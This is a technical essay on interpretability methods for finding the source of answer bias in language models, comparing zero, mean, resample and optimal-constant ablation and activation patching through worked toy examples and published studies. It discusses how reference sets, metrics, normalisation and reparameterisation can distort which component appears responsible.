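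*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured how much the choice of metric and corruption method affects patching results. It patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on prompts that ask for a fact, and compared the effects at different words in the prompt. When the donor prompt named a different subject, the ratio expressing the importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When the corruption was random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, which are on opposite sides of 1.

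Heimersheim and Nanda give two further reasons. A logit difference cancels out the effect of components that raise both answers' logits equally, such as those that detect that a name should come next. It also captures partial effects, while accuracy and other discrete metrics don't change until an answer flips. A discrete metric can therefore make a large contributor look unimportant, or attribute the whole effect to the one component that happens to push the score over the threshold. They consider discrete metrics more suitable for confirming a finding than for searching for one.

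Their examples use the correct-minus-incorrect form, "Mary" minus "John", which makes sense when the correct name changes from prompt to prompt. A component that always lowers the logit of whichever name the sentence repeats would add the same amount to this score every time, but its output would depend on the sentence and it would favour no particular name. K, by contrast, favours one token whatever the input. The argument from linearity applies equally to the yes-minus-no form, so a study of answer bias can follow their advice and always subtract the "no" logit from the "yes" logit, whichever answer is correct.

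Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a logit difference can change for the wrong reason, and they advise checking the logits of the individual answers as well. An ablation that does general damage to the model will push its probabilities towards uniform, which raises a negative difference and lowers a positive one. In a model biased towards "yes", this looks like a reduction in bias. If an ablation halved every d in the example, the average would fall from 2.0 to 1.0, but the yes-rate would stay at 75%. The class averages would reveal the damage because they would go from 4.0 and 0.0 to 2.0 and 0.0, moving closer together instead of both falling.

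Reporting the result as a percentage requires choosing whether to average before or after dividing. Miller and colleagues found that this choice affects the share of a logit difference that survives an ablation. With K zeroed, the average d falls from 2 to 0, so 0% of it survives. Dividing for each input first gives 56%, 43%, −300% and 500%, which average to 75%. Inputs with a d near zero have the most influence on the second result, and a bias is most likely to change the answers to these inputs. Reporting the change in logits avoids the division.

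### A head that favours the first option

The right measure will show K's offset if the ablation removes it. Mean ablation replaces K's output with its average over the reference set, so it removes the offset only if the offset varies across that set.

Take a model that answers two-option questions with a letter, and score it by the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Suppose head F adds 2 to the logit of whichever letter labels the first option. Such a head is plausible. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) summarises earlier work on the language model Chinchilla that found "correct letter heads", which attend to the label of the chosen option and write its letter to the output. A similar head that always attended to the first label would behave like F.

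F adds 2 to the A-minus-B difference when a prompt lists A first and subtracts 2 when it lists B first. If a share q of the reference prompts list A first, F's average contribution, or offset, is 2q − 2(1 − q) = 2(2q − 1). Mean ablation replaces F's contribution with this value.

| Reference set | F's offset | Change on a prompt with A first | Change on a prompt with B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | +2 | 0 | +4 |
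| A first in three-quarters | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| A first in half | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Zero ablation, for comparison | none used | −2 | +2 |

If the average comes only from prompts with A first, mean ablation misses F's push completely on prompts in that format. If it comes from a balanced mix, mean ablation removes all of the push, as zero ablation does. A researcher can keep testing on prompts with A first and take the average from a shuffled set. Taking the average from prompts with A first and testing on a prompt with B first is misleading. The replacement then makes F favour the second option as strongly as it used to favour the first, which produces the +4 in the first row.

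If the test prompts are shuffled too, removing F changes the A-minus-B difference by −2 on half of them and +2 on the other half. These changes cancel, as they do with balanced classes, so the average doesn't move. The model may choose A half the time while still choosing the first option far too often. The measure has to match the suspected preference, which here is for the first option. Removing F changes the first-minus-second logit difference by −2 on every prompt.

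Zhao and colleagues used this cancellation by asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the score for "impaired" minus the score for "healthy" over the two. If e is a constant preference for one letter and t is everything else, the two orders give t + e and t − e, which average to t. This is sensible in a study of how models judge speech, where letter preference is a nuisance, but in a study of letter preference it would remove the effect being measured.

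Shuffling the options would not expose a head that always raises the logit of "A". Its contribution is +2 in either order, so its offset stays at +2 and mean ablation leaves it in place. Only prompts with other labels, or no labels, can make the contribution vary. In real models, the preference for a letter differs from the preference for a position, at least when the models write questions instead of answering them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to generate multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. Llama models favoured A in two of the three tasks. When the researchers removed the letters, the models put the correct answer first even more often, so the letters had been weakening a preference for the first position.

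Some position preferences may survive both precautions. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) used probes and activation patching to separate the step in which a model picks an option from the later step in which it attaches a letter to that option. A component in the earlier step might always write "first option" in the model's internal code, which a later head would turn into A or B depending on the labels. Its output would be the same in both orders, so averaging over a shuffled reference set would preserve it, and mean ablation would not reveal its effect even though the bias in the letters changes with the order.

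### Task prompts, general text and empty prompts

Most researchers average a component's output over the prompts of the task they are studying. This average preserves the effects of the prompts' shared wording and answer format, including any bias they trigger. An average over other text preserves less of these effects.

Suppose several things can trigger K's push of 2, so its average contribution varies with the kind of text. Mean ablation then changes the average d on the task by K's average contribution on the reference inputs minus 2.0.

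| Inputs averaged | K's average contribution | Change in average d on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task questions | 2.0 | 0 |
| The same question format with empty content | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| General text | 0.3 | −1.7 |

Running all three would split the push into 0.3 that K contributes everywhere, another 0.9 that comes with the question format, and 0.8 that appears only with a real question. None of the three averages removes the 0.3. If K's contribution came entirely from a learned bias vector, all three rows would show no change.

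Each alternative has its own problems. A prompt without content may trigger a preference that real questions do not. Song and colleagues found that models lean towards "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer, and they can't know the answer to a question about "N/A". General text rarely stops where a yes/no answer is due, so an average over it mixes in many unrelated network states. Later layers may handle that average as badly as they sometimes handle zeros.

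A LessWrong post, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, illustrates how a reference set can hide a steady contribution. The author looked for the head that drives a learned feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds when a phrase repeats. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its mean raised it by 7%. The author attributes the disagreement to zeroing, because the model never encountered a head with zero output in training. But the mean came from the same 2,000 test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. A head that steadily drove the feature whenever something repeated would give the same two results. Using the head's mean output over the post's control sequences instead could test this explanation, and a clear drop in the feature's activation would favour it. The author tested only one layer of one model and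 did not try that comparison.

Averages also depend on the position in the prompt. Li and Janson average over 20,000 samples separately for each token position, counting from the start. Because their prompts vary in length, they use one average for all positions past the length of the shortest prompt, which keeps the replacement from carrying information about the original prompt. Position can matter a great deal for answer bias, because the answer is due at the end of the prompt, and prompts end at different positions. Suppose a head contributes 2 to d where the answer is due and 0 everywhere else. If only a quarter of the reference prompts end at position 40, the head's average at position 40 is 0.5, and mean ablation on a prompt of that length changes d by −1.5. Counting positions from the end would give an average of 2 and no change, so the study would find the head only because the prompts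 differ in length.

*Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (2025) shows how hard it is to predict which text gives the best average. The paper averages the keys of attention heads (the vectors that determine how much attention each token receives) to identify heads that need only nearby text, and does not ablate anything. On one task, averages from random words worked best and those from a single repeated word worked worst. On another, averages from the current prompt worked best. The length of the random text also affected the results, and since random words carry no information about the task, the paper concludes that the averages contain information about position.

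The number of reference inputs matters too. If n inputs are drawn at random, the error in the estimated offset has a standard deviation of √(var(s)/n), which for V is 0.5 with four inputs and 0.1 with a hundred. Every test input receives the same average, so the error is the same on all of them, and a badly estimated mean makes an unbiased component appear to have an offset.

### Donors that create a bias and donors that reveal one

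Resample ablation and activation patching carry the same risk when the donors are unrepresentative. V has no bias of its own, but if all its donors have the true answer "yes", it contributes +1 on every input. The yes-minus-no differences become 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, the average rises from 2.0 to 3.0, and the yes-rate reaches 100%. Donors with the true answer "no" would lower the average to 1.0. A researcher who used only "yes" donors might conclude that V had been suppressing "yes", even though the shift came entirely from the choice of donors.

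Averages from one class do the same, so replacing V with its average over true "yes" cases changes d exactly as the "yes" donors do. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) took its means from grammatical sentences and not their ungrammatical partners. That suited its purpose, which was to test what happens when a unit takes its typical value for grammatical text, but it would be a poor choice in a study of whether a model calls too many sentences grammatical. The paper also compared its results with zero ablation. The two methods' effects correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose mean activations were close to zero, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differed from zero.

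Miller and colleagues found that donors can steer the answer. They tested a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated everything, the model was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used donors instead, accuracy fell to 0%. Each donor prompt named an athlete from a different sport, so its activations carried a specific wrong answer.

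Donors can also hide a bias, and well-matched ones are the most likely to do so, since a swap cancels any push that both prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to keep track of what each pair of prompts varies and what it holds fixed. Applied to answer bias, that gives a choice of donors like this:

| What differs in the donor | Preference it can expose | Preference it leaves in place |
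|---|---|---|
| The picture or fact, so that the true answer changes | none that is the same for both answers | any push from the wording, labels or format |
| The order of the options | a push towards the first option's letter | a push towards the letter A |
| The label words | a push towards one particular word | a push towards whichever label means assent |
| The whole format, replaced by one in which the model is unbiased | any push that the format triggers | a push present in every format |

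The last row needs a format whose yes-rate matches the true share of "yes" cases on the same questions. Suppose K contributes 2 in the usual format and 0.5 when the model answers with neutral labels. Copying in K's output from the second format lowers d by 1.5 on every input, to 3.0, 2.0, −1.0 and −2.0, which makes all four answers correct. If K contributed 2 in every format, no donor would reveal its contribution, and the researcher would have to use zero ablation or offset removal.

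Changing the labels or the format in the donor run affects more than the bias. A component that normally writes evidence for "yes" may write evidence for another word in that run, so the patch can weaken the model's ability to tell the cases apart. The class averages also help here, because removing a bias moves both by the same amount, while losing evidence brings them closer together.

Selecting only prompts that the model answers correctly can also hide the effect. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* patches between versions of the same question with different answer symbols, a kind of donor that could expose a label preference, but it requires the model to answer both versions correctly. This condition makes sense for studying how models produce the right symbol, which is the paper's purpose. In the K and V example, however, it would exclude input 3, the only input that the model gets wrong because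 of the bias.

The direction of the swap matters too. Copying K's output from an unbiased format into a biased one tests whether the bias needs K, while copying it from the biased format into the unbiased one tests whether K can produce the bias alone. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not equivalent. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, replacing one changes nothing, but inserting either one produces the behaviour. If the behaviour needs both, replacing one removes it, but inserting one does nothing. They suggest using narrow differences between prompts when searching for components and a wide range of prompts when confirming the findings.

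### How far these details move published results

Miller and colleagues tested how much such choices affect published work. They list six choices: how finely to divide the network, whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends to one other component, which value to insert, which token positions to insert it at, whether to destroy a behaviour or restore it, and whether to ablate the proposed circuit or everything outside it. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used a different combination.

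Miller and colleagues mainly tested the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which identifies the recipient in a sentence. In the original study, ablating every head outside the circuit left 87% of the correct-minus-incorrect logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the same circuit but varied the ablation method. When they ablated the links outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the figure rose to nearly 150%, so the isolated circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

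The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. The score rose steadily with the number of sentences used for the averages, and about four were enough to reproduce the original 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over so few sentences pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a larger sample only removes the information. This is the estimation error described above for V, on a real model.

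Results for individual sentences varied so widely that some exceeded 10,000%. A good average can hide large errors in both directions. A comment on another LessWrong post, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, similarly warns that when many parts are ablated at once, a search can settle on a set of important parts whose removal effects happen to cancel out, leaving the right answer for the wrong reason.

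The closest parallel to K comes from a tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues could check against a known program. The network computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its internal links carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that link's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the computation. An earlier study had used zero ablation to decide which links belonged to the true circuit, then compared the results of resampling-based search methods with that list, so the methods appeared to miss links. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the true circuit as well, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

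They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is assumed. In the discussion under their summary of the paper, a reader objected that an average over web text should work as well as zeros for the first kind of circuit, and that "mean ablation" means little until one names the data. The authors agreed that their wording had been imprecise. The objection holds for a push that only the task triggers, but a push also present in web text would survive ablation with the web-text average.

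A reader also asked whether mean ablation is anything more than a way to approximate resampling with less compute. One author replied that a single resample takes no more compute than mean ablation, and that it biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The reader had meant running the model with every possible donor and averaging the results, which takes more compute. On that view, mean ablation and a single resample both approximate the full average. For the logit difference in the linear case, mean ablation equals the full average exactly. The yes-rate is not linear, so mean ablation and the full average can differ, as they did for V.

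## When zero ablation exaggerates a component's effect

Zero is the only common baseline that always removes a push a component makes on every input, but researchers distrust it most because zeroing a component can change the answer by far more than the component contributes. In the four-input example, component K adds 2 to the yes-minus-no logit difference, so zeroing it should lower the difference by 2. If K had further layers after it, the measured drop could be 5, or only 0.6, because later layers might receive a value that never occurred in training, the normalisation would rescale what is left, and other components might change their outputs in response.

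### Values that later layers never receive

Training shapes a network's response only to activations that occur during training. Suppose K's contribution always stays close to 2, and a later neuron pushes towards "no" by 3 logits for each unit that the contribution falls below 1. The neuron is inactive in normal use, so it plays no part in the model's bias and training doesn't correct it. When a researcher zeroes K, the logit difference loses K's 2 and the neuron subtracts another 3. This total drop of 5 takes the logit differences from 4.5, 3.5, 0.5 and −0.5 to −0.5, −1.5, −4.5 and −5.5, and the yes-rate falls from 75% to 0%. The experiment shows the correct direction of K's effect but makes it look two and a half times as large as it is.

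Mean ablation would leave K at 2 and the neuron silent, which is a large part of the case for using averages. But Li and Janson argue that "out of distribution" is too crude a test of a replacement. A neuron's value can usually be worked out from the other neurons in its layer, so almost any replacement, including a mean, produces a combination of values that the network has never processed. That combination does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to the original, whereas even a familiar value can distort the output if it belongs to a different input.

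### A shorter residual stream

A transformer normalises the residual stream before every attention and MLP layer and again at the end. In Li and Janson's simplified form, normalisation divides the vector by its length. Many current models instead divide by the root mean square of the entries, which differs from the length only by a constant factor, and then multiply each entry by a learned number. In both cases, zeroing a component with a large output shortens the vector, so everything that remains is larger after normalisation than it would have been without the ablation.

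Removing a large offset that favours neither answer can change every logit difference. Suppose component N always writes such an offset, with length 8 and at right angles to the rest of the residual stream, which has length 6. The combined length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so without N every other contribution grows by a factor of 10/6 after normalisation. The average squared change in the logit difference is 3.7, nearly as much as the 4 from removing K's real push.

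Unlike rescaling at the final normalisation, rescaling at an earlier layer can turn a "yes" into a "no". An attention head scores each token by multiplying two vectors that it computes from the normalised stream. If both vectors grow by a factor of 10/6, the scores grow by a factor of about 2.8. A head that had split its attention between two tokens 73% to 27% would then split it 94% to 6%, which would change the output that later layers use.

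The same rescaling can hide part of a real push. Suppose removing K also shrinks the final scale by a fifth. The remaining sums of 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5 become 3.1, 1.9, −1.9 and −3.1. The average drop is still 2, but it is 1.5 on the true "yes" cases and 2.5 on the true "no" cases, so an estimate from only one class would be off by a quarter. Holding the scale fixed avoids this, and one of the two attribution methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does so when it calculates gradients.

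### Components that compensate

Researchers call the compensation by backup heads, described earlier, self-repair. If later components restore a fraction ρ of the lost offset, zeroing a constant component changes the logit difference by

−(1 − ρ)b

The earlier estimate of ρ = 0.7 for backup heads gives K's drop of 0.6. If later components add to the drop instead of offsetting it, ρ is negative. The neuron that turned a drop of 2 into 5 corresponds to ρ = −1.5.

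Ablating a component can correctly show an effect larger than the component's own push. Suppose K adds 2 logits towards "yes" directly, and a later head normally reads K's output and adds 1 more because of it. K is then responsible for 3 logits of bias, so a drop of 3 is the right answer. The extra drop is an artefact if the later head responds only when K is missing.

### Deletion, spoofing and the optimal constant

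Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done a task without a given component. They want to measure how much performance drops because information about the input is deleted. Spoofing distorts this measurement, and they distinguish two forms of it. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from the remaining components and make the model behave in ways it never did in training.

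Removing a component's information can raise a model's loss much less than replacing it with misleading information. For example, a classifier might rely on one component to tell two inputs apart and give the correct label a probability of 1 each time. If the component's information is removed and the model responds sensibly, it gives each label a probability of one half, and its cross-entropy loss rises from zero to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the component's output is instead replaced with its output on the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and its loss is infinite.

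To keep spoofing as low as possible, they replace the component's output with the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least. Write M(x) for the intact model's predictions and Mₐ(x) for its predictions with the constant a in place of the component's output. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of KL(M(x) ‖ Mₐ(x))

No formula gives the optimal constant a* directly, so they start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent. They call the resulting loss the ablation gap. No input-independent replacement can have a smaller gap, because a fixed value such as zero is one of the candidates in the minimisation, and a randomly drawn value has an expected loss equal to an average over constants, none of which does better than a*. The optimal constant removes as much information about the input as zero or a random donor does, so they attribute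 any loss those replacements cause beyond its gap to spoofing.

The comparison used GPT-2 small and the task of naming the person who receives something in a sentence. Each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers was ablated separately. The matched donor was the same sentence with other names chosen at random.

| Replacement | Average gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with the matched-donor gap |
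|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random donor (resample) | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over matched donors | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched donor | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing the output did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant. Using a random donor did nearly six times as much damage as the constant, and using the mean did three times as much. The ranking of components under zero ablation was also quite different from the ranking under matched donors. Li and Janson left each component's output unchanged at the first token, where heads tend to put their spare attention. Zeroing it there too might have done more damage.

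Li and Janson point out that the mean would be the optimal constant if the model responded linearly to the component and the loss were squared error. Under the same conditions, a random donor would do twice the damage of the mean. The medians for random donors and means, 17.7% and 33.0%, roughly fit the second prediction. The first clearly fails, since the optimal constant did only a third of the damage of the mean. Nonlinear layers could explain part of that difference, and KL divergence could explain part because it penalises errors in probabilities, not in logits.

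If a component always sends a strong, specific signal, it may have no neutral value, in which case even the optimal constant will leave some spoofing. The constant might also trigger a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many such mechanisms idle.

### Why the optimal constant preserves a bias

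The optimal constant for K is K's own output, so the optimal gap is zero, compared with 0.25 nats for zero ablation. K carries no information about the input, so there is nothing to delete, and on Li and Janson's reading all of that 0.25 is spoofing. But the example has no later layers whose computation a zero could disrupt. The predictions change because zeroing K removes a push towards "yes", and the division into deletion and spoofing does not separate out this effect.

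Head J, which adds 3 on the true "yes" cases and 1 on the true "no" cases, shows how far this can go. Its gaps work out as follows, again with no later layers and no normalisation:

| Replacement for J | Gap in nats | Optimal gap as a share of this gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.185 | 17% |
| Random donor | 0.124 | 25% |
| Mean | 0.064 | 48% |
| Optimal constant | 0.031 | 100% |

These shares are not far from the medians for GPT-2 small. An ordinary offset and the curvature of KL divergence are enough to produce them. The GPT-2 measurements show that zero ablation disturbs predictions much more than a well-chosen constant does, but they can't separate the effect of later layers receiving strange values from the effect of losing offsets that the model uses.

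A short derivation shows why optimal ablation will not find the source of an answer bias. With two possible answers, let p be the intact model's probability of "yes" on an input and q the ablated model's. If a constant can raise or lower the logit difference by the same amount on every input, the slope of the average KL divergence with respect to that amount is

average of q − average of p

The slope is zero at the minimum, so the two averages are equal and the optimal constant leaves the model's average probability of "yes" unchanged. For J, the constant contributes about 1.33, and the average probability stays at 74% and the yes-rate at 75%. Mean ablation preserves the average logit difference, and optimal ablation preserves the average probability, so neither can reveal a push that is the same on every input.

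The same problem affects circuits (small sets of components or links that reproduce a behaviour) when a researcher replaces everything outside them with optimal constants. On the GPT-2 task, Li and Janson found a circuit of 1,000 links, out of 32,491. With optimal constants outside it, its gap was 62% lower than that of the best comparable circuit with means. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier methods suggested. But the constants were fitted by gradient descent to imitate the full model, so they could produce the answer bias themselves, and a circuit without K could still favour "yes" as much as the full model does.

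### Scoring against the right answers

All these gaps measure agreement with the model's original predictions, so a replacement that corrects a mistake counts as damage. In an appendix, Li and Janson give two main reasons for not scoring the ablated model against the true labels instead. First, in ordinary text, a single observed next word gives much less information about the range of likely words than the model's full set of probabilities. Second, a pruned model could score better than the original if the original gives up some performance on one task to do better elsewhere, and the pruned model would then no longer explain what the original does.

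When searching for answer bias, we look for ablations that improve on the original model. In the four-input example, the intact model's average loss against the true answers is 0.372 nats. Zeroing K reduces this to 0.140, which makes the gap −0.232. The gap is negative because the model does better without K.

Optimising the constant is still unsafe even after changing the score. The derivation above still applies, with the true answers in place of the model's own probabilities, so the best constant makes the average probability of "yes" equal to the true share of "yes" cases. Any component that can write a constant towards "no" can do this, whether or not it caused the bias. The table compares K with V, which only distinguishes the two classes, and with a component that normally contributes nothing.

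| Component | Loss when zeroed | Best constant against the true answers | Loss with that constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, the source of the bias | 0.140 | 0 | 0.140 |
| V, which separates the classes | 0.696 | −2 | 0.338 |
| A component that contributes nothing | 0.372 | −2 | 0.140 |

With an optimised constant as the baseline, the component that contributes nothing gets the same score as K, because replacing its output with −2 cancels K's push. Zero ablation improves the loss only when applied to K. Scoring against true answers therefore works best with a baseline fixed in advance, such as zero or the component's output minus its offset.

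### Broader comparisons of zero and the mean

In pruning experiments, zero ablation usually appears to damage a model more than mean ablation does. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* pruned GPT-2 small to the parts it needs to complete three-letter acronyms. Zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the non-embedding parameters before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation could remove 33%, leaving only two attention heads and all the MLP layers, and the model still got every answer right.

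The paper did not test its explanation that zeros disturb later layers. Losing useful offsets, which mean ablation would have kept, could produce the same result.

At other times the choice of baseline makes little difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its zero-ablation experiments using averages over prompts altered to have different right answers. In five models of two to four billion parameters, it ablated the circuit for each of six tasks and measured accuracy on all six. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits of single MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers selected the neurons. The paper's conclusions held in every case.

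This is good evidence that the paper's findings about circuits don't depend on using zeros, but weak evidence that the two methods would agree on a single component such as K. The circuits were large. In Gemma 2 2B, one selection method typically picked 20 or more of the model's 26 MLP layers, and removing that many would probably ruin the answers under either baseline. The paper also measured accuracy on the exact next token, which does not distinguish a shift towards one answer from a general breakdown.

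By contrast, an older paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that zeroing units damaged convolutional image classifiers less than replacing them with their mean. The experiment ablated growing numbers of units in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Because of this result, the rest of the paper uses zeros.

One likely reason is that the units in these networks output zero whenever their input falls below a threshold, so later layers often receive zeros. If a unit outputs 10 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, zeroing it changes its output on only that tenth. Inserting its mean, 1, changes its output on every image, to a value it never normally takes. The average squared change is still slightly smaller with the mean (9 compared with 10), so the linear account would not predict the result. But replacing hundreds of such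 units with their means at once makes every feature slightly active on every image, which the later layers have not learned to handle.

A network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, can also learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson accept that this would make zero ablation a more accurate measure of deletion, but they see two drawbacks. Retraining with dropout produces a different model from the one under study, and dropout tends to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each one harder to identify.

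### One attention head in Gemma-2-2B

The disagreement over one head in Gemma-2-2B, described earlier, illustrates how hard it is to tell an artefact from an offset. A hobbyist published the experiment in May 2026. The repeated-phrase feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a small number of active features chosen from a large set. The head in question was head 3 in layer 12, but the other heads that the write-up lists also gave different results under the two methods:

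| Layer-12 head | Change in the feature when zeroed | Change with the mean inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The two methods sometimes gave similar results. Ablating head 6 with either one reduced the activity of a different feature, which responds to parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30%. This suggests that the head's variation from prompt to prompt, which both methods remove, drives most of that feature's activity.

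The experimenter attributed the result for head 3 to the network's response to a zero it doesn't normally receive, but few computations between the head and the feature could produce such a response. The autoencoder reads the residual stream at the end of layer 12, so the head's output reaches it either directly or through that layer's MLP. The autoencoder's selection of features could also explain the result. It keeps only the 100 strongest of about 16,000 features at each token, so the repeated-phrase feature could drop out because zeroing the head made others stronger.

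A steady contribution from the head, as suggested earlier, would explain the numbers at least as simply. The evidence for either explanation is weak. The experimenter worked in their spare time on one consumer graphics card, used artificial sequences, and did not try resample ablation. The general finding held when they retrained the autoencoder twice with different random seeds, but the percentages come from a single run. They also noted that mean ablation could have hidden the head's role because other heads can take over from it.

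### Telling an artefact from an offset

The size of the gap between zero and mean ablation can't distinguish later layers responding abnormally to the zero from the component pushing every input the same way. Removing the component's offset m gradually can help distinguish these cases. Li and Janson blend a component's original output with its replacement in varying proportions when they search for circuits, and the same idea works on the offset alone. The researcher replaces the output c(x) with c(x) − t·m and raises t from 0 to 1 in steps. The table applies this to K, first with nothing after it and then with the later neuron that reacts when K's contribution falls below 1.

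| Share of the offset removed | K's contribution | Change in d with no later reaction | Change in d with the later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| 100% | 0 | −2.0 | −5.0 |

The first steps agree, and extending them in a straight line gives K's real push of 2 in both cases. The sudden extra drop after the halfway point comes from the neuron. The early steps are most trustworthy for a component whose output normally varies. J contributes anywhere from 1 to 3, so lowering its contribution from 3 to 2 keeps it within the range the later layers usually receive. If the answers shift in proportion even over such small steps, the shift is unlikely to be caused by an unfamiliar value.

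A bend in the line can have more than one cause. A backup head that switches on once enough of the offset is gone would also bend the line, but in the opposite direction. Changes in the normalisation scale would curve it gently throughout, and repeating the steps with the scale held fixed rules out this cause. Even a straight line can include a later component's normal response to the offset. Comparing the line's slope with the component's direct effect, u·m divided by the final scale, shows how much of the total effect passes through later layers.

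It also helps to subtract only the part of the offset along u, the direction that separates "yes" from "no". This leaves the rest of the component's output in place, including any large vector at right angles to u that mainly affects the normalisation. If the yes-rate falls as far as it did under offset removal, the part along u accounts for the result. If the yes-rate hardly changes, the offset must work mainly through other directions, either because later layers turn it into a preference for "yes" or because removing it disrupts them. Removing the parts of the offset along those other directions in small steps can then help distinguish these two explanations.

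For the Gemma head, the experimenter could first multiply the head's mean output by the autoencoder's weights for detecting the feature, which requires no ablation. A large positive result would mean that the head steadily drives the feature. Subtracting the mean output in steps would test this in the running model. If the effects of zero and mean ablation added up, subtracting all of the mean output would cut the feature by 64%, and subtracting a quarter of it would cut the feature by about 16%. If the feature barely changed until most of the mean output was gone and then collapsed, the experimenter's own explanation would look much stronger.

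## Whether a constant push belongs to one component

Suppose these checks confirm that component K adds a constant 2 towards "yes", and that later layers do nothing unusual when K is removed. A researcher could still build a second model that gives the same outputs on every input, but where another component adds the 2 and K adds nothing. Zero ablation would point to K in the first model and to the other component in the second, so its result depends partly on where the weights happen to store the constant.

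### Moving K's push into another component

Call the other component U. It sits in the same layer as K, so neither reads the other's output. Until now it has been part of the rest of the network, where it adds 0.2 to the yes-minus-no logit difference when the true answer is "yes" and subtracts 0.2 when it is "no". To move the push, subtract a fixed vector t from everything K writes and add t to everything U writes:

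[c_K(x) − t] + [c_U(x) + t] = c_K(x) + c_U(x)

The residual stream after the layer is unchanged on every input, so the later layers and the answers are unchanged too. If t is K's whole offset, K now contributes nothing, and U contributes 2.2 on the true "yes" cases and 1.8 on the others.

| Intervention | d on inputs 1 to 4, original model | Yes-rate | d on inputs 1 to 4, rewritten model | Yes-rate |
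|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5, 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 75% | 4.5, 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 75% |
| Zero K | 2.5, 1.5, −1.5, −2.5 | 50% | 4.5, 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 75% |
| Zero U | 4.3, 3.3, 0.7, −0.3 | 75% | 2.3, 1.3, −1.3, −2.3 | 50% |
| Zero K and U | 2.3, 1.3, −1.3, −2.3 | 50% | 2.3, 1.3, −1.3, −2.3 | 50% |
| Mean-ablate K | 4.5, 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 75% | 4.5, 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 75% |
| Mean-ablate U | 4.3, 3.3, 0.7, −0.3 | 75% | 4.3, 3.3, 0.7, −0.3 | 75% |

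Offset removal has the same problem as zero ablation, since it subtracts the 2 from K in one model and from U in the other. Mean ablation gives the same result in both models because a component's average shifts by the same amount as its output. Resample ablation and patching agree across the two models for the same reason, as does Li and Janson's optimal ablation, whose best constant shifts by t. These results match however the later layers respond, because those layers receive the same residual stream in both models.

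t can be any vector, not just K's own offset. A rewrite can therefore give the components in a layer any offsets that add up to the same total, so it can put them in any order of average zero-ablation effect.

We can choose t so that the offset of every component in a layer moves into one shared constant, which makes each component's output average zero over the reference set. Zeroing a component in this model is the same as mean-ablating it in the original. Choosing a baseline therefore also means deciding, before the experiment starts, whether to count each offset as part of its component or as part of the shared constant.

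Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves a similar result for ranking components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights. Multiplying a head's query weights by a number and dividing its key weights by the same number leaves its attention unchanged but rescales the gradients, so suitable numbers can produce any ranking of the heads. In 66 tests on text classifiers, a median of only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three after such rescaling. In one classifier, removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads left an accuracy of 50.92% or 94.84%, depending on which of two equivalent versions was used to rank the heads.

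Ablating the heads gave the same top three in all 66 tests, and Kim recommends ablation as one of the remedies. But the rewrites in these tests left every head's output unchanged, so ablation had to give the same result each time. Moving a constant from one head to another does change the heads' outputs, and zero ablation would fail that version of the test.

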